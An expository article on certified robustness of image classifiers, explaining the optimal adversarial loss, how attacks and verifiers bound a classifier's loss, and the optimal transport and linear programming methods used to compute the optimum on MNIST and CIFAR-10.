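# How close certified robust classifiers come to the optimal adversarial loss

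## Two questions about robustness: one classifier or every classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of such inputs to computer security. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks by searching for a small harmful change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. An attacker can compute these harmful changes easily, but random changes rarely fool a classifier unless they are large, so a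 good score on ordinary test images is weak evidence that a classifier will withstand an attack.

One question is how well a particular classifier withstands the adversary, which certified robustness methods answer with proofs. Another is how well the best possible classifier could do, since on some data every classifier must get some examples wrong. Both answers are error rates, so it is legitimate to subtract one from the other, but interpreting the difference takes more care.

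### What the adversary may do

The threat model is the set of changes the adversary may make to an input. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, write N(x) for the set of inputs the adversary can produce from x. Usually N(x) contains every input within distance ε of x, where ε is the adversary's budget.

Distance is measured with a norm, a rule for the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), explains that for an input with two coordinates, the permitted region is a square under ℓ∞, a circle under ℓ2 and a diamond under ℓ1. The choice of norm matters a good deal in high dimensions. Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits,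 have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. A budget is therefore meaningless without its norm, and so is a comparison of two losses at the same ε in different norms.

The usual threat model also assumes that the adversary acts after training, on the inputs the classifier has to label, that the adversary knows the classifier completely, including its parameters, and that the true label stays the same. The idea also applies beyond images. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, give the example of a spam email that gets past a filter after its sender deletes a single harmless word, with distance measured by the number of edits.

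### The loss of one classifier and the loss of the best one

Fix a distribution of labelled examples (x, y) and a classifier h. The adversarial loss of h is

L(h) = average over (x, y) of [ 1 if some x′ in N(x) has h(x′) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ].

The classifier h counts as correct on an example only if it gives the right label at every point x′ in N(x), including x itself.

The optimal adversarial loss adds a second quantifier in front of that one:

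L* = the minimum of L(h) over all classifiers h.

L* is the minimum over all possible classifiers, including functions that no one could write down, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution and without limits from training data or computation. (For some threat models it is strictly an infimum, a value that classifiers approach but may not reach.) *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) calls this the agnostic-learner setting, because the minimum does not depend on whether the learner uses neural networks, kernel machines or anything else. A classifier that attains the minimum is called an adversarial Bayes classifier, as in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), after the ordinary Bayes classifier, which is the best possible one when there is no adversary.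 When ε = 0, L* equals the ordinary Bayes error, which remains because the same input can carry different labels.

With a positive budget, L* can exceed zero even when every input's label is certain. Bhagoji and colleagues start from the observation that if the adversary can turn two examples of different classes into the same input, no classifier can classify both correctly.

A example with four points on a line shows how to find the optimal adversarial loss, L*. Class A has points at 0 and 1, class B has points at 1.5 and 4, and each point has weight 1/4. The adversary has a budget of 0.3, so it can move both 1 and 1.5 to 1.25. Whatever label a classifier gives to 1.25, it misclassifies at least one of these two points, so L* is at least 1/4. Now consider the classifier that assigns label A below 1.35 and label B from 1.35 upwards. The adversary can't move 0 or 1 above 1.3, or 4 below 3.7,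 so it can only cause an error on the point at 1.5. This classifier's adversarial loss is therefore 1/4, which matches the lower bound, so L* = 1/4.

A threshold at 1.25, the midpoint between the classes, also makes no mistakes on unaltered data, and many people would pick it by eye. But it is a bad choice here because the adversary can move 1 up to 1.3 and 1.5 down to 1.2, both across the threshold, which makes the loss 1/2.

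In this example, the four points are the whole distribution. Researchers often treat a real dataset the same way, and the L* they get is the finite-sample optimum. This can differ from the population optimum, which is the L* of the distribution the dataset came from.

### Attacks from below, verifiers from above

One can check N(x) by eye when the inputs lie on a line, but not when the classifier is a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Researchers therefore usually cannot compute L(h) exactly, so they bound it from above and below.

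An attack searches N(x) for an error. A common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The attack-tested loss is the share of examples on which known attacks make h err. A successful attack finds a real error, but a failed search does not show that N(x) is free of errors. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. Inferring robustness from failed attacks also requires assuming that the search is exhaustive or that the bad inputs fill some minimum share of the space. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it resists the known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it.

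A verifier is a program that takes one classifier, one input and one budget, and returns either a proof that no permitted change alters the prediction or the answer "unknown". The certified loss is the share of examples for which the verifier fails to prove that h is correct throughout N(x), and certified accuracy is one minus that. Correctness has to be checked separately, because a proof of stability can also hold for a classifier that gives the same wrong prediction throughout N(x).

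A complete verifier decides every case, so its certified loss equals L(h), but the problem is NP-complete for the common type of network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged). Most verifiers for larger networks are therefore incomplete. They replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, often a convex relaxation, and check that instead. The larger set may contain activations that no real input causes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, but it must include every true one. If everything in the larger set has the right label, so does everything in the true set. A wrong label in the larger set may come from a real adversarial example or from the relaxation, and the check does not show which.

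Two chains of inequalities follow:

L* ≤ L(h) ≤ certified loss of h

attack-tested loss of h ≤ L(h)

L* is at most L(h) because h is one of the classifiers in the minimum. L(h) is at most the certified loss because a sound verifier cannot certify any example the adversary can break. The attack-tested loss is at most L(h) because an attack can only find errors that exist. These bounds assume that all the losses use the same examples and threat model, and that the verifier is sound. Some verifiers give only probabilistic guarantees, for instance at 99.9% confidence, and Li and colleagues cite work in which researchers used floating-point rounding errors to fool verifiers that were complete in theory.

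*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports results for a small network on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. PGD broke 10% of the inputs, and a verifier based on semidefinite programming, a slow but fairly exact relaxation, certified 88%. The network's adversarial loss on those inputs is therefore between 10% and 12%. A faster verifier based on linear programming certified only 42% for the same network, a certified loss of 58%.

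Verifiers can also be combined, since each input needs only one valid proof. At a budget of 0.25, the semidefinite verifier certified 22% of the inputs and the linear one 14%, and together they certified 36%. PGD attacks succeeded on 58%, so the adversarial loss was between 58% and 64%. With the semidefinite verifier alone, the upper bound would have been 78%.

An attack-tested loss alone gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on L*. Both are at most L(h), but either can be the larger. With the threshold at 1.25 again, a weak attack that shifts each point by at most 0.2 moves 1 to 1.2 and 1.5 to 1.3. It finds no errors, so the attack-tested loss is 0, which is below L* = 1/4. An attack that uses the whole budget gives a loss of 1/2, which is above L*.

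Loss under attack is still useful once L* is known. If it exceeds L*, the classifier is certainly suboptimal, and a better attack can only increase the measured gap. Bhagoji and colleagues compare trained networks with the optimum in this way, and they note that the loss they measured under PGD is only a lower bound on the networks' adversarial loss. Every classifier's certified loss, by contrast, is an upper bound on L*. This bound can be very weak, since a certified loss of 60% is compatible with an L* of 59% or of zero.

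### Three parts of the gap

Real classifiers come from a restricted family, such as all the settings of the weights in one network architecture. Write L*(H) for the lowest adversarial loss in the family H. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, point out that shrinking the family can only raise the minimum, so L* ≤ L*(H) ≤ L(h) for every h in H. The distance from certified loss to optimum then splits exactly:

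certified loss − L* = [certified loss − L(h)] + [L(h) − L*(H)] + [L*(H) − L*].

None of the three brackets can be negative. The verification gap, certified loss − L(h), is robustness that the classifier has but the verifier cannot prove. The training shortfall, L(h) − L*(H), is how far the loss of h exceeds the lowest loss possible with the same architecture. The architecture shortfall, L*(H) − L*, is the excess loss that would remain even after perfect training within that architecture.

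Suppose that the verifier for the four points is slightly loose and checks a budget of 0.4 when the true budget is 0.3. With the threshold at 1.35, it certifies 0 and 4. It cannot certify 1, because a shift of 0.4 would carry that point across the threshold to 1.4, although the real adversary can move it only to 1.3. It also cannot certify 1.5, which is truly vulnerable, so the certified loss is 1/2. With the threshold at 1.25, the verifier certifies the same two points and the certified loss is still 1/2, but 1 and 1.5 are now both truly vulnerable. A third classifier that always answers "A" also has a certified loss of 1/2, since it gets both A points right under any perturbation and both B points wrong. If its family contains only constant classifiers, training cannot reduce that loss.

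| Classifier | Family | Adversarial loss | Certified loss | Verification gap | Training shortfall | Architecture shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1.35 | all thresholds | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold at 1.25 | all thresholds | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always "A" | constant answers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Threshold at 1.45 | all thresholds | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

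The first three classifiers are all 1/4 above the optimum, each for a different reason. A better verifier would help only the one with its threshold at 1.35.

The last row has the same loose verifier but no gap. Moving the threshold from 1.35 to 1.45 leaves the adversarial loss at 1/4, but puts the point at 1 far enough from the threshold for the verifier to certify it. The verification gap therefore depends on both the classifier and the verifier. Certified training makes use of this by fitting a network to provable bounds on its worst-case loss, so that a verifier can succeed afterwards. Adversarial training instead fits the network to the output of attacks. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers fail to certify the resulting networks in reasonable time, even when the networks hold up well against attacks.

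Maleki and Adibi report a real case of the same confusion. They tested a second network with the same architecture, trained with a linear relaxation. At a budget of 0.1, the semidefinite verifier gave both networks a certified loss of 12%, while the linear verifier gave 58% for the first and 18% for the second. A reader with only the linear verifier's figures would conclude that the first network was far more fragile. PGD broke 10% of the inputs on the first network, so its true adversarial loss was between 10% and 12%, and the remaining 46 to 48 points of the 58% were verification gap.

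Attacks and verifiers can bound the verification gap in this way, but they do not separate poor training from a limited architecture. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were far above the optimum, but left open whether the networks' expressiveness or the optimisation was responsible. Repeated training runs can partly separate the two. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) documents differences in certified robustness between networks that differ only in their random training seed, and these differences are larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods. Because such networks share an architecture, they have the same L*(H) and the same architecture shortfall, so the spread must come from the training shortfall, the verification gap, or both.

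## How the optimal adversarial loss is derived and computed

One can find L* by inspection for four points on a line, but finding it for thousands of images requires a theorem that replaces the minimum over all classifiers with a problem a computer can solve. Every version of that theorem starts from conflicts, which are sets of examples from different classes that the adversary can turn into the same input. Counting the errors that these conflicts force is hard because accepting an error on one example can resolve many conflicts at once.

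### Two classes and optimal transport

Suppose that two classes, A and B, are equally likely, and pair off all the A examples with all the B examples in some way. A pair costs 0 if the adversary can merge its two members, which means that N(x) and N(x′) share at least one point. Otherwise it costs 1. Let C be the average cost of the cheapest pairing. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that

L* = (1 − C) / 2.

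C is an optimal transport cost, the minimum cost of rearranging one distribution into another, where the cost usually grows with distance. For continuous distributions, a pairing becomes a coupling, which is a joint distribution of (x, x′) in which x follows class A's distribution and x′ follows class B's.

If the adversary cannot merge any pair, C is 1 and L* is 0. If some pairing consists entirely of mergeable pairs, C is 0 and L* is 1/2, so no classifier can do better than random guessing. When the adversary's budget is zero, C is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error.

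The half of the proof that bounds the loss from below is short. A classifier h is called safe on an example x if it classifies every point in N(x) correctly. It is safe on at most one member of a pair that the adversary can merge, and on at most two members of any other pair, so the number of safe members is at most 1 plus the cost of the pair. Averaged over the pairing, the number of safe members is 2(1 − L(h)). Therefore 2(1 − L(h)) ≤ 1 + C, which rearranges to L(h) ≥ (1 − C)/2.

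The other half of the proof shows that some classifier reaches this bound. It uses Kantorovich duality, a theorem that says the minimum cost of pairing the examples equals the optimal value of a second problem. That problem assigns a number to each example, and the numbers in any pair may differ by no more than the pair's cost. Because the costs here are only 0 and 1, Bhagoji and colleagues construct an optimal solution that uses only 0 and 1. This solution specifies which examples to classify correctly, and a classifier can be built from it. The proof requires N(x) to be closed and to vary with x without sudden jumps, which holds for the usual norm budgets.

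For those budgets, two balls of radius ε intersect exactly when their centres are at most 2ε apart, so the only information needed from the data is the distances between examples of different classes.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, derive the same formula by a shorter route. They consider the region where a classifier answers B. The adversary can move an A example into the region if the example is within ε of it, and can move a B example out if the example is within ε of the outside. The loss therefore depends on how much of class A the region contains after growing by ε, and how much of class B it contains after shrinking by ε. Strassen's theorem expresses C using a region that grows by 2ε for one class and is unchanged for the other, and Pydi and Jog show that the two versions have the same optimum. They also show that L* reaches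 1/2 exactly when one can pair all of class A with all of class B so that the two examples in each pair are within 2ε of each other.

Their paper also separates two kinds of adversary that are easy to confuse. The first can move each input by at most ε, while the second can move a whole class distribution by ε on average, so it can move some inputs further than ε if it moves others less. Suppose class B is always at 0, class A is uniform between 0 and 1, and ε is 1/4. The first adversary can merge 0 with any A example up to 1/2, so C = 1/2 and L* = 1/4. The second can squeeze class A into the interval from 0 to 1/2 and spread class B evenly over the same interval, moving each class by 1/4 on average. This makes the classes identical, so the optimal loss is 1/2. Certified classifiers almost always face the first adversary, so a limit computed for the second would be too pessimistic for them.

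### From transport to matching

Now let the distribution be a dataset with k examples of each class. Its conflict graph has one vertex for each example and an edge between two examples of different classes whenever the adversary can merge them. A matching is a set of edges in which no example appears twice. If the largest matching has M edges, the cheapest pairing contains M free pairs and k − M pairs that cost 1. Then C = (k − M)/k, and

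L* = M / 2k.

For the four points on a line, the only conflict is between 1 and 1.5, so M = 1, k = 2 and L* = 1/4, as before.

The number of conflicts alone does not determine the optimal loss. Suppose classes A and B have ten examples each, and one A example conflicts with all ten B examples while the other nine A examples have no conflicts. The graph has ten edges, but its largest matching has size M = 1, so L* = 1/20. A classifier can achieve this loss by getting only that A example wrong. If the ten edges instead join ten separate pairs, M = 10 and L* = 1/2.

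The König–Egerváry theorem links conflicts to errors. In a bipartite graph, the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge is the same size as the largest matching, which here is M. If a classifier gives up on the M examples in that set, no conflict remains among the other 2k − M. It can then answer A at every point the adversary could reach from a remaining A example, and B everywhere else. This classifier is little more than a lookup table for the dataset, which is one reason to distinguish the finite-sample optimum from the population optimum.

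To compute M, Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the distance between every A example and every B example, give each pair more than 2ε apart a penalty of 1, and pass the table of penalties to a standard assignment solver. The distances do not depend on ε, so they only need to be calculated once.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the adversary may be able to move three examples to the same point, which an ordinary graph cannot represent because each edge joins only two vertices. Dai and colleagues therefore use a conflict hypergraph, in which a hyperedge can join any number of vertices. A set of examples forms a hyperedge if they all belong to different classes and their neighbourhoods N(x) have a common point.

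They also allow soft classifiers, which give each class a probability and draw the answer at random. The adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose its change before the draw. For an example v = (x, y), let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the true label y anywhere in N(x), and let p_v be the weight of the example in the dataset. The optimal loss is the solution of a linear program:

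The optimal adversarial loss L* satisfies 1 − L* = max Σ p_v q_v, where q_v ≥ 0 for every example v and the values of q_v in each hyperedge sum to at most 1.

Every classifier satisfies the hyperedge constraints, because the members of a hyperedge share a point and the probabilities at that point add up to 1. Conversely, any q that satisfies them comes from a classifier. At each input x̃, this classifier gives each class the largest q_v among the examples of that class that the adversary could have turned into x̃. The examples that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the values add up to at most 1, and any leftover probability can go to any class. The program therefore gives the exact optimum for soft classifiers.

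Take three equally likely examples u, v and w, one from each of three classes. If the adversary can perturb any two of them to the same point, but not all three, the constraints are q_u + q_v ≤ 1, q_u + q_w ≤ 1 and q_v + q_w ≤ 1. Adding them gives q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 3/2, so accuracy is at most 1/2. Setting every q to 1/2 achieves this, so L* = 1/2. If the adversary can perturb all three to the same point, the constraint is q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1, so accuracy is at most 1/3 and L* = 2/3.

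With unequal weights, the best accuracy in the first case is the largest weight or 1/2, whichever is greater. In the second case, it is the largest weight. (Dai and colleagues print these expressions as losses, but their program yields them as accuracies.) The triple conflict makes no difference once one example carries at least half the weight, because the classifier then does best by giving that example's label everywhere.

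Each linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes the adversary's strategy:

The optimal adversarial loss L* satisfies 1 − L* = min Σ z_e, where the sum runs over all hyperedges e and the minimum is over weights z_e ≥ 0 such that, for every example v, the weights of the hyperedges containing v add up to at least p_v.

The adversary picks a meeting point for each hyperedge e and sends at most z_e of each member's weight there. A classifier can be right about only one class at a time at that point, so the point adds at most z_e to its accuracy. With the three pairwise conflicts, the adversary sends each example to each of its two meeting points half the time. Each meeting point then receives 1/6 from each of two classes and adds 1/6 to the classifier's accuracy, for a total of 1/2 over the three points. If an optimal strategy in the dual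 covers an example v with more than its own weight, every optimal classifier has zero robust accuracy on v (q_v = 0).

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, extend the theory to many classes with continuous distributions, and to adversaries who are penalized for the distance they move inputs instead of facing a fixed limit. The adversary moves the distribution of each class, and the best classifier picks the class with the most mass at each input. Its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest distribution that covers all the moved ones, and with a fixed budget the adversary tries to minimize that total. The mass of 1/6 at each of three meeting points is a small example of such a covering distribution.

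García Trillos and colleagues prove that the adversary can plan its attack on groups of K or fewer examples, where K is the number of classes, and then combine the groups into a full strategy. This is a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which couples K distributions instead of the usual two. It is more general than the linear program but harder to solve, and they warn that standard solvers may become too slow beyond four classes.

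### When randomness helps

Ordinary classifiers are hard, meaning they give each input one label. A rounding argument shows that with two classes they can do as well as soft ones. Given any soft classifier, we draw a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then keep each A example with q_v > t and each B example with q_v ≥ 1 − t. Two examples in conflict cannot both be kept, because their probabilities would then add up to more than 1, so a hard classifier can get all the kept examples right. Each example is kept with probability q_v, so on average over t the hard classifiers match the accuracy of the soft one, and at least one of them must do as well or better.

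The argument does not hold for three classes. In the case with only pairwise conflicts, a hard classifier can get only one of the three examples right, so its loss is at least 2/3, while the soft optimum is 1/2. When all three examples share a point, the optimal loss is 2/3 for both hard and soft classifiers.

From here on, L* for more than two classes means the soft optimum. No hard classifier can have a lower loss than L*, but even the best one may be unable to reach it, so a certified network could show a gap to L* that no deterministic classifier can close. The hard optimum would be a fairer comparison in such cases, but computing it requires finding the set of non-conflicting examples with the largest total weight (the maximum weight independent set), which is an NP-hard problem.

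### Bounds for large datasets

The full linear program is often too large to write down. With ten classes of 1,000 examples each, about 10^30 sets of examples could be hyperedges. Finding the real ones also takes work. Under an ℓ2 budget, a set of examples is a hyperedge if the smallest ball that encloses them has a radius of at most ε. Dai and colleagues compute that radius from pairwise distances alone. If D is the matrix of squared distances and **1** is a column of ones, the sphere through all the examples has radius r, where

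r² = 1 / (2 · **1**ᵀ D⁻¹ **1**).

(If the centre of that sphere lies outside the convex hull of the examples, some of them are redundant and a smaller ball encloses them all.) For three points at distance 1 from one another, r² = 1/3 and r ≈ 0.577. The adversary can merge any two of them with a budget of 0.5, but needs about 0.577 to merge all three. Under ℓ∞, it can merge all three as soon as it can merge every pair, because boxes with parallel sides that overlap in pairs always have a common point.

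Dai and colleagues avoid solving the large program by bounding L* from both sides. For the lower bound, they keep only hyperedges with at most m members. This removes constraints, so the maximum accuracy cannot fall and the loss cannot rise. The truncated program exactly solves a game that is easier for the classifier, because the adversary must also give it a list of m labels that includes the true one. The loss is 0 at m = 1, where the list contains only the true label, while at m = K the list contains every label and adds no information.

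Solving each pair of classes separately by matching and then combining the results gives a lower bound that takes less computation. This bound corresponds to an adversary who must choose a pair of classes before seeing the input. Dai and colleagues found it much looser than the bound from truncation.

The upper bound comes from a generalisation of the Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees that a graph contains an independent set of at least a certain size. Give each example v a non-negative weight w_v. Then some conflict-free set S has total probability

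P(S) ≥ Σ p_v w_v / (w_v + total weight of the neighbours of v),

where the sum runs over the examples with w_v > 0. To see why, draw examples repeatedly at random in proportion to their weights, and keep each one that turns up before any of its neighbours. No two kept examples conflict, and the fraction in the formula is the chance of keeping v. A hard classifier can be right on all of S, so 1 − P(S) is an upper bound on the hard optimum and therefore on L*.

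The choice of weights greatly affects the formula's guarantee. Suppose one example conflicts with ten others and there are no other conflicts. With equal weights, the formula guarantees a conflict-free set of only 1/11 + 10/2 ≈ 5.1 examples out of 11. With zero weight on the example that conflicts with the rest, it guarantees all ten of the others. Dai and colleagues take their weights from the solution of the program truncated to pairs, which already gives low values to examples with many conflicts.

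Three equally likely points at distance 1 from one another, one in each class, show how the quantities compare under an ℓ2 budget:

| Budget | Conflicts | Truncated to pairs | Soft optimum L* | Hard optimum | Caro–Wei bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.577 | pairs only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.577 and above | all three at once | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

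The lower bound is exact for soft classifiers in the middle row, and the upper bound is exact for them in the last row. When the two bounds are equal, they determine both optima, so there is no need to solve the full program. On image datasets, the bounds are nearly equal at small budgets.

### Cross-entropy

Most neural networks are trained on cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the true label), because the error rate does not change smoothly with their parameters. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) computes the lowest value of this loss under attack for two classes. The permitted values of q are the same as before, but the objective is now to minimize −Σ p_v log q_v. The paper's algorithm starts with a guess of one probability for each class. It then solves a linear program that either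 proves the guess optimal or splits the examples into two groups, and repeats the process on each group.

The logarithm in cross-entropy changes which classifier is optimal. If one A example conflicts with ten equally likely B examples, the error rate is lowest when the classifier gives the A example's correct class a probability of 0. Cross-entropy would then be infinite, so the optimal classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1/11 for the A example and 10/11 for each B example. García Trillos and García Trillos later proved the corresponding result for many classes, with the same hypergraph constraints. They also cover a family of losses that runs from the error rate to cross-entropy and beyond.

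A classifier with nearly optimal cross-entropy does not necessarily have an error rate near L*. For two classes, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* bounds the excess error rate in terms of the excess cross-entropy. The bound is informative when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, which roughly means that any two optimal classifiers differ only where the label does not affect the adversarial loss. The four points on a line fail this condition. In that example, averaging two optimal solutions can produce a poor classifier, since thresholds at 1.1 and 1.35 both achieve the optimal loss of 1/4 but a threshold at 1.25 has a loss of 1/2.

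### Gaussian classes, where certification reaches the optimum

Bhagoji and colleagues found L* in closed form for one family of continuous distributions. The two classes are equally likely and follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With no adversary and Σ equal to the identity, the best classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearer mean, and its error is Q(‖μ‖₂).

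An adversary can shift every input of the first class by −z and every input of the second by +z, for some fixed z within the budget. The classes are still normal, but their means are now μ − z and −(μ − z). No classifier can have an error below Q(‖μ − z‖) against this attack, where ‖μ − z‖ = √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)) is the length relative to Σ. The adversary picks the z that minimizes this length, and α* is the minimum. Since other attacks may cause a higher error, L* ≥ Q(α*).

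For the other direction, take a linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of w·x. The most that an adversary can change w·x is ε‖w‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm: ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget. The adversarial loss of the classifier is therefore

Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

By convex duality, the expression in brackets equals α* at the best w. The two bounds are therefore equal, so L* = Q(α*), and a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers.

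Suppose that Σ is the identity, μ has length 2 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The best attack moves straight towards the other class, so α* = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and L* = Q(1.5) ≈ 0.067. Without an adversary, the error would be Q(2) ≈ 0.023.

Now let μ have 100 coordinates of 0.2 each, and let the ℓ∞ budget be 0.1. The length of μ is again √(100 × 0.04) = 2, so the error without an adversary is the same. The adversary can halve every coordinate, which leaves a vector of length 1 and gives L* = Q(1) ≈ 0.159. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, it can reduce every coordinate to zero, so L* = 1/2.

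The best classifier can also depend on the budget. Let μ have one coordinate of 1 and 100 coordinates of 0.1, with the ℓ∞ budget still at 0.1. The adversary can erase all the small coordinates and reduce the large one to 0.9, so L* = Q(0.9) ≈ 0.184, and the optimal classifier uses only the first coordinate. The classifier that is best without an adversary uses all 101, and its loss under attack is about 0.262. On unaltered data, the robust classifier does worse, with an error of 0.159 against 0.079. Bhagoji and colleagues trace this trade-off to the mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data. When the two match, as with an ℓ2 budget and identity covariance, the same classifier is best at every budget.

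Linear classifiers can be verified exactly, without relaxation. The largest possible change in w·x is exactly ε‖w‖∗, so a verifier can certify an example if and only if w·x has the right sign and an absolute value greater than ε‖w‖∗. The certified loss therefore equals the adversarial loss. For Gaussian classes with a known μ, the optimal linear classifier has a certified loss of exactly L*, and the verification gap, training shortfall and architecture shortfall are all zero. Certification therefore does not in itself force a classifier's loss above the optimum. A learner that has to estimate μ from a finite sample will generally do worse, and Bhagoji and colleagues also derive the lowest expected loss in that case, assuming a normal prior on μ.

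### How the optimum responds to small changes

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) compares the optimal classifier under attack with the ordinary Bayes classifier. If the Bayes classifier has a smooth boundary and the class densities cross cleanly there, the optimal boundary under attack lies, at least locally, within a distance proportional to the attack budget ε. The shift can still be large. In the example with 101 coordinates, a budget of 0.1 turns the optimal boundary by 45 degrees.

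The optimal loss can jump when the data barely move. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and an ℓ1 budget of 1. The adversary can move all three to the origin, so L* = 2/3. If the third point shifts outwards by any amount, the adversary can no longer merge it with either other point, and L* drops to 1/3.

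A fixed limit on how far the adversary can move an example causes this jump, because a pair of examples at distance 2ε is in conflict and a pair slightly further apart is not. Kim and Kwon replace the limit with a penalty that rises smoothly with the distance moved, for instance (distance/ε)^p with p > 1, which approaches the fixed limit as p grows. They prove that, under conditions that include a unique solution to the dual problem, the optimum computed from n examples then varies around its average by order 1/√n. That average may differ from the population optimum, and their result for variation around the population optimum applies only to data smoothed with random noise.

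They also bound how much worse a classifier that is optimal for the sample does on the whole distribution. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the expected excess loss with n examples is at most of order n^(−1/d). For images with 784 pixels, halving that bound would take 2^784 times as many examples. If the data lie in a set of much lower dimension, roughly that dimension replaces d in the exponent.

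## The optimum computed on image datasets

In three studies published between 2019 and 2023, overlapping groups of researchers computed the optimal adversarial loss for standard image datasets and compared it with the loss of adversarially trained networks. At most of the perturbation budgets used to test networks, the finite-sample optimum was zero, meaning that some classifier can label every image in the dataset correctly under any perturbation within the budget. The trained networks came fairly close to the optimum on some simple two-class tasks but were far from it on photographs.

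### Two classes at a time

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues took classes 3 and 7 from each of three datasets. These are handwritten threes and sevens in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels). With 2,000 training images per class, each task had 4 million pairs of images that might conflict.

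For comparison, they adversarially trained a small convolutional network on each greyscale task and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the CIFAR-10 cats and horses. Without an adversary, the networks were 99.9% accurate on the greyscale tasks and 97% accurate on CIFAR-10. Under PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget, their loss exceeded the optimum even at budgets where training worked, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

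Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails because the adversary can push a large share of the images close to the decision boundary. This is plausible for MNIST, where threes and sevens already conflict at a budget of 3.8. It is less plausible for CIFAR-10, where the optimal loss for cats and horses stays at zero up to a budget of about 4. Between 1.5 and 4, adversarial training did not find a classifier that makes no errors on these images, although one exists, so if the images were close to the network's decision boundary, that boundary was in the wrong place.

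### Cross-entropy and soft labels

Part of this gap could come from training networks on cross-entropy instead of the error rate. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues tested this by computing the optimum for cross-entropy on the same pairs of classes, but with 5,000 images per class. With two equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 1/2 for every image has a cross-entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so the optimum lies between 0 and 0.693. It stayed at 0 until the budget reached about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10.

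On the greyscale tasks, adversarial training came close to the optimum. These are the cross-entropies on the Fashion-MNIST training images:

| ℓ2 budget | Adversarial training | With soft labels | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.305 |
| 5.0 | 0.451 | 0.419 | 0.401 |

Ordinary training treats every image as certainly belonging to its class. Soft-label training instead uses the probability that the optimal classifier gives to the correct class. For an image that conflicts with many others, this probability can fall below 1/2, which would train the network toward the wrong answer, so the researchers set a minimum for it. Soft labels removed about half of the excess at a budget of 4.6 and nearly two thirds at 5.0.

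The gap was much larger for the error rate than for cross-entropy, so the choice of objective matters. But it cannot explain the whole gap, because the networks also fell short of the optimum on the quantity they were trained to minimize.

One result in the 2021 paper is impossible if taken at face value. At a budget of 5.0 on Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet-50 had a cross-entropy of 0.387, below the optimum of 0.401. The researchers measured the network's loss with AutoAttack, a widely used collection of strong attacks, and an attack can only understate the true loss. If both figures refer to the same images, AutoAttack missed at least 0.014 of the ResNet-50's loss. The soft-label network's measured loss at that budget was only 0.018 above the optimum, so its true excess could be considerably larger.

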